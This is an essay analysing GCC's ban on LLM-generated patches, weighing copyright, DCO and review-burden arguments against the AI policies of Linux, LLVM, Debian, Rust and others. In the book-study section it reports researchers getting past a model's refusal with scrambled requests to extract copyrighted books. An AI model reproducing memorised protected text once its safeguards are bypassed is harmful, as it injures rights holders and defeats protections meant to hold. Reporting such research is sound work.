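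Free-software projects have worried about human copying for decades. In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put Unix code into Linux. The Linux kernel adopted the DCO the following year, largely in response. Under the GNU coding standards, contributors must never look at Unix source code while working on GNU. Someone who vaguely remembers how a Unix program works may still write a replacement, but should try to give it a different internal structure.

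GCC's developers therefore can't fairly be accused of ignoring the human risk. They manage it with rules that a careful person can follow.

Andreas (2026), a developer of the Haskell compiler GHC, wrote in July that someone was more likely to violate a licence by carelessly copying from another project than by using an LLM. He saw no realistic way to check whether generated code infringed, and thought GHC's AI policy needed at most one line making contributors responsible for the licence compatibility of generated code.

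There is some evidence that people often copy code. GitHub (2023) cited research on Java projects which found that up to 11 percent of repositories may contain code resembling answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, mostly without attribution. But a repository counts toward that figure if it contains just one such snippet, and many repositories have no reviewers, so the figure is weak evidence about patches to a compiler. Andreas was giving a maintainer's impression, and he may well be right about the past, when people wrote nearly all code. As LLMs write more of it, the balance could change even if people remain just as careless.

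### Albert and Wakely on who can know

Albert and Wakely had argued about this on the GCC mailing list on 17 April. Wakely began by asking how Albert, as the human in the loop, could attest that the LLM's output wasn't copied almost verbatim from another project. He argued that people who write code themselves know they didn't copy it, while people who use an LLM have to trust that it didn't.

Albert replied that the risk was real but manageable, because the DCO already covered it. His sign-off applied to the code "whether I typed it, pasted it, or produced it with an LLM." A person who pastes code from another project without checking creates the same risk, and GCC handles that by making the signer legally responsible.

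Wakely didn't dispute that the burden falls on the signer, but he argued that a signer who used an LLM lacks the knowledge to take it on. People know whether they typed or pasted something, but if the LLM copied it, he asked, "how would you know?" He said anyone who asserts that LLM code isn't copied from the training data is "making a claim they can't back up."

Bloch's testimony shows that people don't always know when they have copied, so Wakely's premise is too strong. But they know a lot about their own history, such as where they used to work and whether they had another compiler's source open that morning. They can also decide not to paste. As Albert says, a careless person who pastes is in much the same position as a careless person who uses an LLM. But a careful programmer can avoid nearly all copying, whereas a careful LLM user can review every line and still not recognise a function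 from a project they have never read.

Albert also argued that copied code would do GCC little harm, because compilers are so specialised that an LLM would most likely reproduce code from GCC itself or another free compiler. He thought the only free compilers with incompatible licences were those under version 2 of the GPL alone, such as the old Open64. If copied code did get into GCC, the project could add an attribution or rewrite the code once somebody noticed.

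This is a good argument about how bad the damage would be, but it has gaps. Compatible licences still have conditions. LLVM's licence, for example, requires anyone who copies its code to keep the copyright notices, which an LLM may leave out. A contributor also can't assign the copyright in LLVM's code to the FSF. GCC's runtime libraries are a harder case because they become part of the programs that people build with GCC. They have a special licence exception that allows those programs to be closed-source. Code from an ordinary GPL project lacks that exception, so even GPL code could cause a licence problem in the runtime libraries.

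Albert ended by saying that he saw a very low risk and, as the person signing off, was willing to take it. Wakely answered, "That doesn't mean the project has to be willing to take it." This is probably also his best reply to the Opennet objection. GCC can't exist without code from people, so it has to accept the risk that some of them copied it, but it managed without LLM code for more than three decades and can still do so.

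The strength of this objection depends on how much more legal risk AI-written code carries than human-written code. On that question, Albert cited a study by GitHub, and Wakely cited one about books.

### How often LLMs reproduce code

GitHub (2021) studied an internal trial in which nearly 300 employees used Copilot, its programming assistant, in their daily work. A filter searched 453,780 suggestions of Python code for those that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training data. This was about six average lines, since brackets and punctuation counted as words.

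The filter found 473 suggestions, and removing near-duplicates left 185. Of these, 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the obvious way to do a common task. The other 41 looked like real quotations, or about one in every 11,000 suggestions.

Albert used that rate, which sounds tiny because Copilot makes so many suggestions. The study also gives it as one quotation per ten weeks of use, or about five a year per user. But the study counted quotations that Copilot suggested, whether or not people accepted them, and most were very common code. All 41 appeared in at least ten files in the training data, and 35 of them in more than a hundred.

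Albert concluded that nobody could own such common code. That is often true of short standard idioms, but code can also be common because many people have copied it. In 2021 Copilot reproduced a famous function from the game Quake III, including the original comments. The function was widely available online, but it was licensed under the GPL.

The study could not detect copies shorter than 60 words, and it would have missed many in which Copilot had renamed the variables, because each new name breaks the run of matching words. It covered one language and an early model that completed code as people typed, whereas people now ask agents to write whole patches. Wakely objected that GitHub sells the tool, which is a reason for caution, though GitHub published the matching code so that others could check the classification.

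Later researchers looked for copies more aggressively. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) took Java methods (functions) of at least ten lines from popular projects under the GPL and similar licences. They gave GPT-4 each method's name, inputs and description, asked it to write the code, and compared the results with the originals using a plagiarism detector. When they also gave GPT-4 the rest of the class (the unit of code that contains the method), the detector flagged nearly three times as many methods.

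That result partly supports Albert. The code around a GCC patch is GCC's own, so if an LLM reproduces code from memory, it will probably reproduce GCC's. The risk would be greater for a new component modelled on another project, because the surrounding code would resemble that project's. Colombo and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to copy any known implementation, and found no sign that it could recognise when it was doing so. A contributor therefore can't answer Wakely by saying that the prompt told the LLM not to copy.

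A plagiarism detector can't tell copying from coincidence, since there may be only a few sensible ways to write a method. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) addressed this by comparing pairs of models, one trained on the code in question and the other an earlier or sister version without that training. They counted a function as memorised only if the first model reproduced it and the second did not. In one set of Python functions, the first model produced near-verbatim versions of 1.6 percent, but the second did so for 1.2 percent. Counting matches alone would therefore have greatly overstated what the first model had memorised from that training.

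Meeus and colleagues also looked for generated code that copied logic but worded it differently. An AI agent ran the original function and the generated one on the same inputs, and counted them as equivalent if they behaved the same at least 80 percent of the time. Comparing the text alone missed more than 90 percent of the functions that this test caught.

| Study | What the LLM worked from | What counted as a match | Result |
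|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2021 | Employees' everyday Python work | At least 60 identical "words", excluding standard code | 41 of 453,780 suggestions |
| Colombo and colleagues | Name, inputs and description of an existing method | A plagiarism detector flagged it | 239 of 6,917 methods |
| Colombo and colleagues | The same, plus the rest of the class | A plagiarism detector flagged it | 675 of 6,917 methods |
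| Meeus and colleagues | Opening line of a function from the training data, plus the code before it | Nearly the same text | 0.3 to 1.0 percent of functions |
| Meeus and colleagues | The same | Same behaviour, different text | 0.3 to 3.4 percent of functions |

The last row is not a rate of infringement, because copyright doesn't protect what a function does. But the row above it leaves out some legally risky code. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that similarity in the non-literal parts of a program, typically its structure, can still support a claim. The legal risk in these tests is probably somewhere between the two rows, and only a court could determine where.

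The higher percentages also come from tests that asked for existing code, whereas someone fixing a GCC bug usually wants code that nobody has written yet. Only GitHub measured everyday work, and its figures are five years old. Meeus and colleagues tested open models and found that a 32-billion-parameter model memorised functions in this looser sense 20 to 70 percent more often than its 7-billion-parameter version. This is a reason to doubt Albert's assumption that newer models will copy less, although commercial services may filter their output.

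None of the three studies tested compiler patches. The chance that an ordinary GCC bug fix contains a long passage copied from someone else's project looks low, probably well under one percent but not zero, and the contributor can't tell which patches contain copied code. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) cites another study, by Xu and colleagues, which found that leading LLMs reproduced code strikingly similar to open-source programs, often without licence information.

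### The book study

Wakely answered GitHub's figures by citing *Extracting books from production language models*. For that paper, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright, out of four commercial LLMs in August and September 2025. They gave each LLM the opening words of a book and told it to continue exactly as in the original. If that worked, they kept asking for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words as extracted.

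Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Gemini produced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book, and Grok produced 70.3 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, so the researchers sent scrambled versions of the request until one worked. After 258 attempts, it produced 95.8 percent of the book. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and stopped after the first chapter, having produced 4 percent of the book. Claude produced four books almost whole, but most of the experiments recovered no more than 10 percent of the text.

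Another member of the GCC mailing list soon noticed the instruction to reproduce the text exactly, and doubted that the LLM was to blame in that case. This person wrote that GCC shouldn't accept code from people who deliberately prompt an LLM for copyrighted material, but that this is a different problem from ordinary use.

The criticism is fair about frequency. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another LLM was already known to have memorised, and they didn't claim to measure how often copying happens by accident, so GCC can't use the study to estimate how many patches would be affected. The study does show that commercial LLMs can memorise very long texts nearly word for word, and that the companies' safeguards don't reliably stop the models from reproducing them. Wakely cited it to argue that vendors' assurances aren't enough, and it supports that argument quite well.

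The list member's suggested rule wouldn't cover Wakely's main worry, though, which is that a contributor could ask for a bug fix in good faith and receive someone else's code. In GitHub's trial, users received quotations without asking for them, except in occasional deliberate tests.

### Checking the output

If the problem is that contributors can't know whether AI-generated code copies existing code, better tools might help. At the end of GitHub's study, its author wrote "I know when I'm quoting" and said Copilot should tell its users when it is quoting. In 2023, GitHub introduced a feature that flags suggestions matching public code. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool that searches for the likely origin and licence of generated code.

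GCC could have accepted long LLM patches if contributors attached a report from such a tool. The reports would catch the most embarrassing cases, such as a whole function copied from LLVM. But nobody could use them to certify that a patch is original, because the tools can't search code that isn't public, and the results of Meeus and colleagues suggest that text matching misses most reworked copies.

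Agents can also copy code that an LLM doesn't remember, because they can download another compiler's code and read it while working on a patch. To replace a protected program safely, programmers use clean-room engineering, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original code writes the new program. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) points out that a coding agent removes this separation, since the same agent can read the old code and write the new. The new code may look quite different and still derive from the original.

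This kind of copying should be easier to detect than copying from memory. The agent's log normally lists the files it opened, so a contributor could check whether it had read LLVM's code. That would give Albert a partial answer to "how would you know?", since the log covers what the agent read during the task but not what was in its training data.

### The lawsuits so far

Courts haven't settled how much any of this matters. The main cases are against companies that build LLMs, not against people or projects that used the output.

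In 2025 two US judges held, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, that training an LLM on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of plaintiffs had shown the LLMs reproducing substantial parts of their books. The rulings are therefore weak evidence about how courts would treat an LLM that does reproduce substantial parts of a work. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies it had downloaded, which is a separate issue from what its LLMs reproduce.

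A German court reached the opposite conclusion in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics. It held that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and the memorised lyrics inside the model could be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026. Memorisation is also an issue in the New York Times's case against Microsoft and OpenAI, and in a case that Concord and other music publishers brought against Anthropic. Both cases were still ongoing then.

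The case closest to GCC's situation is a lawsuit that a group of programmers brought against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot in 2022. Their complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, alleges that Copilot outputs verbatim and near-verbatim copies of open-source code in violation of the licences. The programmers also say they are at a "great evidentiary disadvantage" because only the companies know what is in the training data. Wakely's hypothetical contributor has the same difficulty. In 2024 the judge dismissed a claim that Copilot had unlawfully removed copyright information, because the programmers hadn't shown output identical to their own code. They appealed. Claims that the companies broke open-source licences survived.

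The legal status of deliberate AI rewrites is also unclear. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code, and within two days people had used AI to produce rewritten versions. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Anthropic's takedown notices reached the direct copies but not the rewrites, and no court has decided whether AI output based on supplied code counts as independent creation.

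Other projects are just as unsure. In the Haskell Discourse thread *Common legal questions around LLMs?*, a developer was collecting questions about the EU and the United States, hoping the Haskell Foundation could put them to a lawyer. While the law is this unclear, a volunteer project can reasonably decide to wait. It could also reasonably accept the code, because years of lawsuits over LLMs haven't yet included a well-known case against a free-software project for merging LLM output.

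### Who pays if a patch turns out to be copied

On Slashdot, gweihir agreed with Nurgled that a ban could shift liability to the contributor, and thought GCC could then simply replace the code. In the FreeBSD Forums thread *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?*, a user compared an LLM ban to a ban on stealing GPL code by hand. The user argued that neither stops every bad actor, but both give honest people clear guidance and shift responsibility to those who break the rule.

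A ban can't shift as much responsibility as this suggests. In the United States, someone who distributes a copied work infringes copyright even if they believed it was original. The rights holder isn't bound by GCC's policy, so it could still demand that the FSF, or a company that ships GCC, stop distributing the code, and sue if they refused.

Good faith mostly affects the amount of damages. For works registered in time, a US court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work without proof of loss. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum sometimes falls to $200 if it was innocent. A project that had banned long LLM patches would find it easier to show that it hadn't been reckless. It would also have a stronger complaint against the contributor, who broke an explicit rule, but that complaint may be worth very little because most volunteers couldn't pay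 for a serious copyright case.

The DCO already shifted some liability to contributors, as Albert said. GCC could also have accepted LLM code and stated that contributors were responsible for it, roughly as Andreas suggested for GHC. Andreas thought it impossible to say whether such a rule would protect maintainers, though he hoped it would help. So shifting liability doesn't explain very well why GCC chose a ban. The ban's main advantage over a responsibility clause is that fewer copied lines get into the compiler if people obey it. GCC also avoids having to explain why it asked contributors to certify something they had no way of knowing.

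A commenter on Hacker News thought none of this was a problem in practice, because the AI companies are confident enough in their filters to promise to cover copyright claims against paying users. Such promises, known as indemnities, do exist, but the passages another commenter quoted in support limit them to Microsoft's commercial customers, Anthropic's customers making authorised use of its services, and OpenAI's enterprise customers. Microsoft also requires the customer to have used its content filters.

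In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared the terms of nine AI programming tools as of February 2026. All nine make the user responsible for the output. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored its filtering or citation features, and it excludes test versions of its services. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or what the user has paid, whichever is greater.

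If a volunteer with an ordinary Claude subscription sends GCC an AI-written function that copies someone else's code, and the rights holder sues the volunteer, Anthropic's consumer terms offer almost no protection. If an engineer at a large company sends the same function using an enterprise account, the AI company may defend the engineer's employer. But in either case the rights holder could instead sue the FSF or a Linux distributor. Neither was the AI company's customer, and the indemnities in these terms don't appear to cover them.

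Treude found that Cursor, Replit and JetBrains require users to cover the companies' losses from certain claims. A volunteer who fixed a GCC bug with one of those tools could, at least on paper, owe money to the tool's maker.

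## The objection that large projects already accept AI code

The Linux kernel, LLVM and Debian accept AI-written code despite this legal uncertainty. Commenters at OpenNET cited this as a second objection to GCC's ban. The objection is that GCC's caution is either unnecessary, because the danger must be small if major projects accept AI code, or futile, because the code will reach GCC and its users anyway.

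Christopher Albert had made a milder version of the argument in April, warning on the GCC mailing list (2026) that under a strict rule GCC risked "falling behind projects that take a more pragmatic line". Andrea Pinski replied that OpenJDK rejects AI patches. Each could find a respectable project that agreed, so the projects' reasons are more informative than a count of projects on each side.

### Linux and the end of the label

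The kernel's rules came out of the 2025 Maintainers Summit, a meeting of its leading developers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developers agreed that a human must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions weren't welcome, and that people should disclose the tools they used. Sasha Levin wrote up the agreement, and the document was released with Linux 7.0.

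The current version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* treats legal risk as a concern. All code must be compatible with version 2 of the GPL, and only a human may certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The submitter must review the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licensing rules and take full responsibility for it. So the kernel leaves the legal risk to the submitter, whereas GCC refuses the patch.

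Wakely described GCC's April draft as similar to the kernel's position, but the kernel's current rules don't give his reason for barring an LLM from signing the DCO. They say that only humans can legally certify it, and they don't say who owns the output.

Much of the rest of the Linux kernel's document is about stopping unverified bug reports and untested fixes from wasting maintainers' time. An AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to write a program that triggers it, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real. If the bug is real, writing and testing a fix is "not optional". The document recommends doing this in the same session, while the model still has its reasoning about the bug available. GCC's rule is almost the reverse. An LLM may find a bug, but a person must write any fix longer than about 15 lines.

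The kernel has been less successful at getting people to disclose AI use. Its original rule asked for an "Assisted-by:" line naming the agent and the model version. In the draft that Van Assche (2026) quoted on the kernel's mailing list, the stated purpose was to help track AI's evolving role in development, which is neither a legal reason nor a complaint about quality. In July, Brauner's (2026) patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* proposed dropping the model names because they gave proprietary software companies free advertising. According to the discussion of the patch, at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before applying patches.

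The first test version of Linux 7.2 had 706 commits with the label, about 5 percent of the total. A former member of the kernel's technical advisory board gave that figure on the Linux kernel mailing list (2026) and argued that the project should either enforce the rule seriously or drop it. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 14,000 commits LLMs contributed to, but if the share were 15 percent, some 1,400 commits would contain unlabelled AI work.

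OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026) reports that the Maintainers Summit agreed in October to drop the requirement. Some requests for disclosure may remain, because a separate kernel document on generated content still contained one in July, when developers discussed an earlier removal patch on the Linux kernel mailing list.

Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, opposed the change. He accepted that some people would always cheat, but thought the community should still state formally what it expected. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that telling people not to use AI for certain tasks was like telling them not to use compilers. He expects developers to work hard and understand what they are doing, and thinks that has little to do with their choice of tools.

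The comparison is reasonable as a point about competence, but it doesn't help with copyright. A compiler translates code that somebody has written, so the machine code still contains that person's expression. An LLM that gets a one-sentence request supplies most of the expression itself. One reader of the OpenNET report argued that the prompt is the real source code, which would make it doubtful whether anyone can publish generated code under the GPL. That seems wrong, because the GPL defines source code as the form people prefer for making changes, and kernel developers will keep changing the C code, not the prompt. Still, the argument shows that Torvalds's decision hasn't settled the legal question even for people who follow the kernel closely.

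### LLVM, Debian and Rust

LLVM is the best comparison for GCC because it does the same job. The draft AI policy that LLVM developers debated in late 2025 is mainly about review burden. It treats AI output as a suggestion that contributors must review, test and understand before asking anyone else to look at it. It also encourages newcomers to keep their first contributions below 150 added lines, not counting tests.

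That limit is ten times GCC's and has a different purpose. The draft's author chose the number by looking at the size of recent patches and called it "completely arbitrary". The limit applies only until a newcomer has gained the maintainers' trust, whereas GCC's copyright threshold applies to everyone, including people who have worked on the compiler for twenty years.

The draft does have a section on copyright, which says that AI raises many unanswered questions and makes contributors responsible for having the right to submit their code. It also says that regenerating somebody's protected work with an AI tool doesn't remove the copyright, and that any offending code will be deleted.

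One LLVM developer still wanted a complete ban, partly because AI had already taken up scarce reviewing time and partly because neither the author nor the reviewer of a patch can know whether the LLM copied something. The developer conceded that people could copy code too, but said decades of experience showed that humans didn't do it with the "trivial ease" that AI tools had shown. This is very close to Wakely's argument, so LLVM's developers heard the objection that worried GCC's developers, and the project still chose to allow AI code.

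Debian, a Linux distribution maintained by volunteers, voted on the question in August. The ballot had eight proposals, ranging from a ban to several kinds of permission. The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). It asks contributors to meet the usual standards and encourages but does not require them to disclose AI use. It takes no position on whether AI output is copyrightable or derived from other people's work. Members are to avoid material "whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify".

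The first reason given for the proposed ban was copyright. Supporters of the ban argued that Debian already refuses human-written software whose copyright or licence is unclear, so LLM output shouldn't get a special exception. This is a good reply to the complaint that bans single out AI, although it assumes that the copyright or licence of all LLM output is unclear enough to fail the existing test. The other reasons were inaccurate output, the loss of new contributors who learn the work, and the conduct of AI companies.

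The ban would have changed Debian's Social Contract, the project's founding promise to its users, so it needed three votes in favour for each one against. Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) show that 144 voters ranked the ban above "none of the above" and 257 ranked it below, so it would have failed even if it had needed only a simple majority. Voters preferred the winning proposal to the ban by 287 to 115, and to a proposal that allowed AI code but asked people to disclose any significant use by 203 to 148.

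The vote shows that Debian's developers wanted to allow AI tools, but not that the code is legally safe, because the text they chose explicitly leaves that question open. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that a person reviewing a Debian package still has only the change itself to go on, as they did a year earlier.

Rust's policy covers only rust-lang/rust, the repository that holds the compiler and standard library. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026), written by the policy's original author, lists three main problems, and copyright isn't among them. First, a polished patch no longer shows that its author made an effort or understood it. Second, the project had 1,281 open pull requests and too few reviewers. Third, some people were pasting reviewers' comments into an LLM and pasting back its answers.

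Nelson's examples would be familiar to GCC's reviewers. Some people submitted risky changes to the compiler's optimisations as their first contribution. Others cited a command that mostly looks for stray spaces as "verification". Nelson also explains that reviewers catch bugs, but much of their work is deciding whether a change is a good idea at all. A reviewer still has to make that decision when an LLM patch passes every test.

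Rust may not belong on a list of projects that accept AI code. In July, Bright (2026) compared projects' policies in *Generative AI and D* and summarised Rust's as forbidding contributors to submit code written by AI. This is a second-hand summary, as Walter Bright created the D programming language and was collecting examples for D's own debate. Nelson describes Rust's policy as much stricter than its previous practice but short of a ban on LLMs, because Rust works by consensus and its members don't agree about AI.

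### Projects that refuse on legal grounds

Pinski used OpenJDK as his example on the GCC mailing list, partly because of its concerns about intellectual property. Contributors to OpenJDK sign an agreement that makes Oracle a joint owner of their work, and Oracle also sells Java under commercial terms. A contributor can't share ownership of code that nobody owns, so AI code creates nearly the same problem for Oracle's agreement as for the FSF's copyright assignments.

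QEMU gives the clearest legal reason. In 2025 it adopted a rule declining contributions believed to include or derive from AI-generated content. It explained that the copyright and licence status of such content was unsettled, so contributors couldn't credibly claim to meet the terms of the DCO. GCC's rule has much the same wording, and its working group had listed QEMU's policy as background. The similarity suggests that GCC's drafters borrowed from a rule whose stated purpose was legal. They may have copied the wording without adopting the reasoning, but the similarity and the GNU line threshold together make the copyright explanation more likely.

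The projects most closely related to GCC are the GNU Binutils, which include the assembler and linker that turn GCC's output into finished programs, and glibc, GNU's C library. People had suggested their rule on AI code as a model for GCC, which helps explain where GCC's policy came from. But their rule shouldn't count as independent support, because these projects share the FSF, the GNU guidelines on copyright and several developers with GCC, including O'Donell. If the GNU view of AI and copyright is mistaken, all of them could be making the same mistake.

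Bright also listed glibc among the projects that reject or severely restrict AI code. But his 6 July message put GCC in the same group three weeks before GCC announced a policy, so it isn't reliable evidence of either project's formal rules.

### What each project stands to lose

A project can accept AI code because it has less to lose. The table shows who holds the copyright in six projects and what would happen if some of the accepted code had no owner, or if an LLM had copied it from a GPL-licensed program. Debian isn't included because it mostly packages other people's software, under many different licences.

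| Project | Licence | Who holds the copyright | If nobody owns the AI code | If the AI code came from a GPL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | GPL, version 3 or later | The FSF for assigned code, otherwise contributors or their employers | The GPL can't protect those lines | Often usable with the right notices, except in the runtime libraries |
| Linux | GPL, version 2 only | Thousands of people and companies | The GPL can't protect those lines | Usable only if the licence versions match |
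| QEMU | GPL, version 2, for the whole program | Contributors or their employers | The GPL can't protect those lines | Usable only if the licence versions match |
| OpenJDK | GPL, version 2, with an exception | Oracle, jointly with contributors | Oracle can't own or license those lines | Oracle can't include them in its commercial versions |
| LLVM | Apache 2.0, with exceptions | Contributors or their employers | Little changes | LLVM has to remove them |
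| Rust | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Contributors or their employers | Little changes | Rust has to remove them |

Code that nobody owns is a much smaller problem for LLVM and Rust than for GCC. Their licences already let a company build a closed product from the code, as long as it keeps the notices. If 1,000 lines of LLVM turned out to be in the public domain, the company would gain only the right to leave the notices out. LLVM's acceptance of AI code is therefore almost no evidence about whether such code weakens the GPL.

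On copied code, however, the table supports the objectors. GCC can usually keep code copied from other free compilers, as Albert argued, but LLVM can't keep code copied from GCC. If an LLM is asked to write an optimisation for LLVM and reproduces one from GCC, LLVM ends up containing GPL code, and companies build LLVM into closed products. Accidental copying is therefore a greater risk for LLVM than for GCC, yet LLVM accepts AI patches. Wakely's question, "how would you know?", is a good one, but it can't by itself explain why GCC is stricter than LLVM.

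Linux is the hardest case for GCC's defenders because it accepts AI patches of any length. Like GCC, it relies on the GPL, and it can't use GCC's code because the two projects' versions of the licence conflict. Far more companies depend on Linux than on GCC, and many of them employ lawyers who could object to what their programmers sign.

One difference is that the kernel has no central owner. Thousands of people and companies each own part of its copyright, so it has no system like the FSF's copyright assignments that a patch with no owner could disrupt. But QEMU has much the same licence as Linux and no central owner either, and it refuses AI code. The two projects face about the same legal uncertainty and have made opposite decisions about who should bear it, so a project's legal position doesn't determine its policy.

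This limits what anyone can infer from the kernel's practice. Debian, LLVM and the kernel leave the legal questions open or hand them to contributors, and none of them argues in writing that there is no risk. If all three have avoided legal trouble so far, that is some evidence about how likely trouble is, but it doesn't show how much harm it would do to GCC.

It is still some evidence, and GCC shouldn't ignore it. A year or two of AI patches in Linux and LLVM without a successful copyright claim would suggest that copying is rare or that rights holders don't think such cases are worth bringing. The wide use of AI code may also protect GCC. If a court ruled that ordinary use of it was unlawful, the largest technology companies would have a strong interest in changing the law or paying for a settlement, and GCC would probably benefit. But wide use wouldn't protect GCC from a narrower claim,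 such as one that a particular function in GCC came from a particular company's compiler.

Other projects' experience also gives GCC a reason to wait, because GCC can learn from it without taking the same risk. GCC can lift its ban with one change to a web page, whereas removing several years of merged AI code could take a very long time. While it waits, GCC loses the patches it turns away. That makes a temporary rule like GCC's much easier to defend than a permanent one.

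### When a project can't keep AI code out

A ban on AI proved futile for Libreboot, which makes free firmware for starting up computers. The project prohibited all use of AI in October 2026 and dropped the prohibition in November. OpenNET's *Проект Libreboot отменил полный запрет на код, созданный при помощи AI* (2026) explains that its developers still oppose AI, but Libreboot depends on Linux and two firmware projects, coreboot and EDK2, which all accept AI-generated changes. Libreboot didn't have enough people to maintain its own versions of coreboot and EDK2 without that code. It now accepts useful AI-assisted work from trusted professionals who understand every line.

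GCC is in a much stronger position because its own developers write most of the compiler. It does import some parts, though, and the exemption for imported code lets AI-written code into GCC's source tree. With libsanitizer, which comes from LLVM, it could happen like this:

1. A programmer asks an LLM for a 100-line fix to LLVM's library for detecting memory errors, checks the result and sends it to LLVM.
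2. LLVM's reviewers accept it.
3. A GCC developer updates libsanitizer by copying in a newer version of LLVM's files.
4. Somebody uses GCC to build a program with memory checking switched on, and the 100 lines run as part of that program.

This can happen without anyone evading the ban. In its notes on the library, GCC asks people to send any substantial change to LLVM first, a practice much older than the AI policy.

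For the GPL this hardly matters, because the FSF doesn't own the library and LLVM's licence already permits closed versions.

Copied code is a bigger problem. If the LLM copied those 100 lines from a proprietary product, the rights holder might well complain to LLVM first, and GCC could then import the corrected version. But GCC's old releases would still contain the copied lines.

GCC also depends on LLVM's reviewers to keep out bad code, and one participant in the LLVM debate described how their checks might fail. A company's employee submits a poor AI-written change. Two maintainers withdraw from the review because they are too busy. The only reviewer left is a colleague whose managers require AI tools, and who approves the change. If that happened in the memory-checking library, GCC's developers could unknowingly import the bad code. The damage would usually be limited, because developers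 mostly use memory checking while testing their programs and leave it out of the versions they ship.

Review burden explains the exemption better than concern about bad code does, because other people have already reviewed imported code. Other projects' rules also cover roughly the code that each project reviews itself, whatever the stated reason. Debian's proposed ban would have exempted "upstream" software, the programs Debian packages but doesn't write. In October the computer maker System76 banned AI-generated contributions to its Pop!_OS distribution and COSMIC desktop because of the load on maintainers. According to OpenNET's *Проекты Pop!_OS и COSMIC запретили приём изменений, созданных через AI* (2026), it exempted a catalogue of add-ons by outside developers, for which its reviewers check the security settings but not the code.

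GCC imports a nontrivial share of its code. Its D compiler, for example, uses a front end that the D project maintains, so D's eventual decision on AI, the subject of Bright's message, could affect GCC more than LLVM's decision does. But nobody can get a new optimisation into GCC by contributing it to LLVM, because LLVM's optimisations work on different data structures. The parts that make GCC valuable, such as its C and C++ front ends and its optimisers, are developed only in GCC, so the ban still covers them.

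A chip company might publish an LLM-written GCC back end as a separate project and then ask GCC to import it. But if the back end works only inside GCC, it would be hard to argue that it belongs primarily to another project. GCC's maintainers could refuse it under the policy as written, although they would have to judge for themselves where it primarily belongs, since GCC doesn't define "primarily".

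## Whether good AI code would change the answer

GCC adopted its ban "for the time being", and the reason for the ban determines what could end it. If GCC refuses LLM patches because they are bad, it should relax the rule as LLMs improve. If the reason is copyright, better code wouldn't solve the problem. The table shows how four possible developments would affect each reason. Review burden has its own column because better code wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

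| Development | Copyright reason | Quality reason | Review burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM patches become as good as those of GCC's best developers | Stays, and may grow as people edit less | Disappears | Each patch takes less time, but more arrive |
| LLMs become reliable reviewers | No change | Weakens | Shrinks, if maintainers trust them |
| US courts decide that detailed prompting makes someone an author | Ownership matters less, but copying is still a risk | No change | No change |
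| Tools reliably trace copied code to its source | Copying matters less, but ownership is still unclear | No change | Shrinks slightly |

Better LLMs can make the ownership problem worse because a developer who finds nothing to fix adds nothing that they could own.

### Albert's fixes to the Fortran compiler

The best evidence that LLM-assisted code can meet GCC's standards is Christopher Albert's GCC commits, all of which he said had used some help from LLMs. GCC Newspaper's *Policy on use of LLM tools and bug fixes* (2026) reports that he said this when he posted a link to the commits, after telling the mailing list about his AI tools. He then made the whole repository public for anyone "interested in my workflow".

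Albert's name appears on 26 entries between 14 February and 13 April in the change log for GCC's Fortran front end (GCC 2026), and three of those entries also name another developer. Some of the bugs he fixed were old. One that he fixed in April, number 79524, dates from about 2017. GCC numbers its bug reports in order, and new reports in early 2026 had numbers above 124,000. Another of his fixes stopped GCC from warning that a loop might run past the end of an array in cases where the code inside the loop might never run.

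The log has no entry reverting any of the 26 up to 20 July or from 25 August to 15 November. It does include other reverts, such as one in February, when a maintainer undid another contributor's patch the day after it went in.

At least three of Albert's fixes needed more work, though:

- On 14 February, Albert and Harald Anlauf added a function that counts loop variables. Eleven days later Albert extended it to cover blocks of code it had missed.
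- On 12 March he changed how the compiler cleans up after a faulty declaration. Three days later he changed the order of the clean-up in the same function, in response to a new bug report.
- On 7 April he made the compiler continue with an empty value when it met an unexpected expression in an array's initial values. Two days later he added an error message. In July Jerry DeLisle reworked the same function for the same bug, and also changed two earlier steps in how the compiler handles such expressions.

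In the last case, Albert seems to have treated a symptom and DeLisle then fixed the cause, although the log contains no explanation of the change. If so, this is a mild example of Richard Biener's worry that a reviewer will accept a plausible patch without seeing what is wrong with it. But other developers in the log also return to a bug two or three times, so three follow-ups among 26 entries isn't obviously a high rate. A fair comparison would need hand-written fixes for equally hard bugs.

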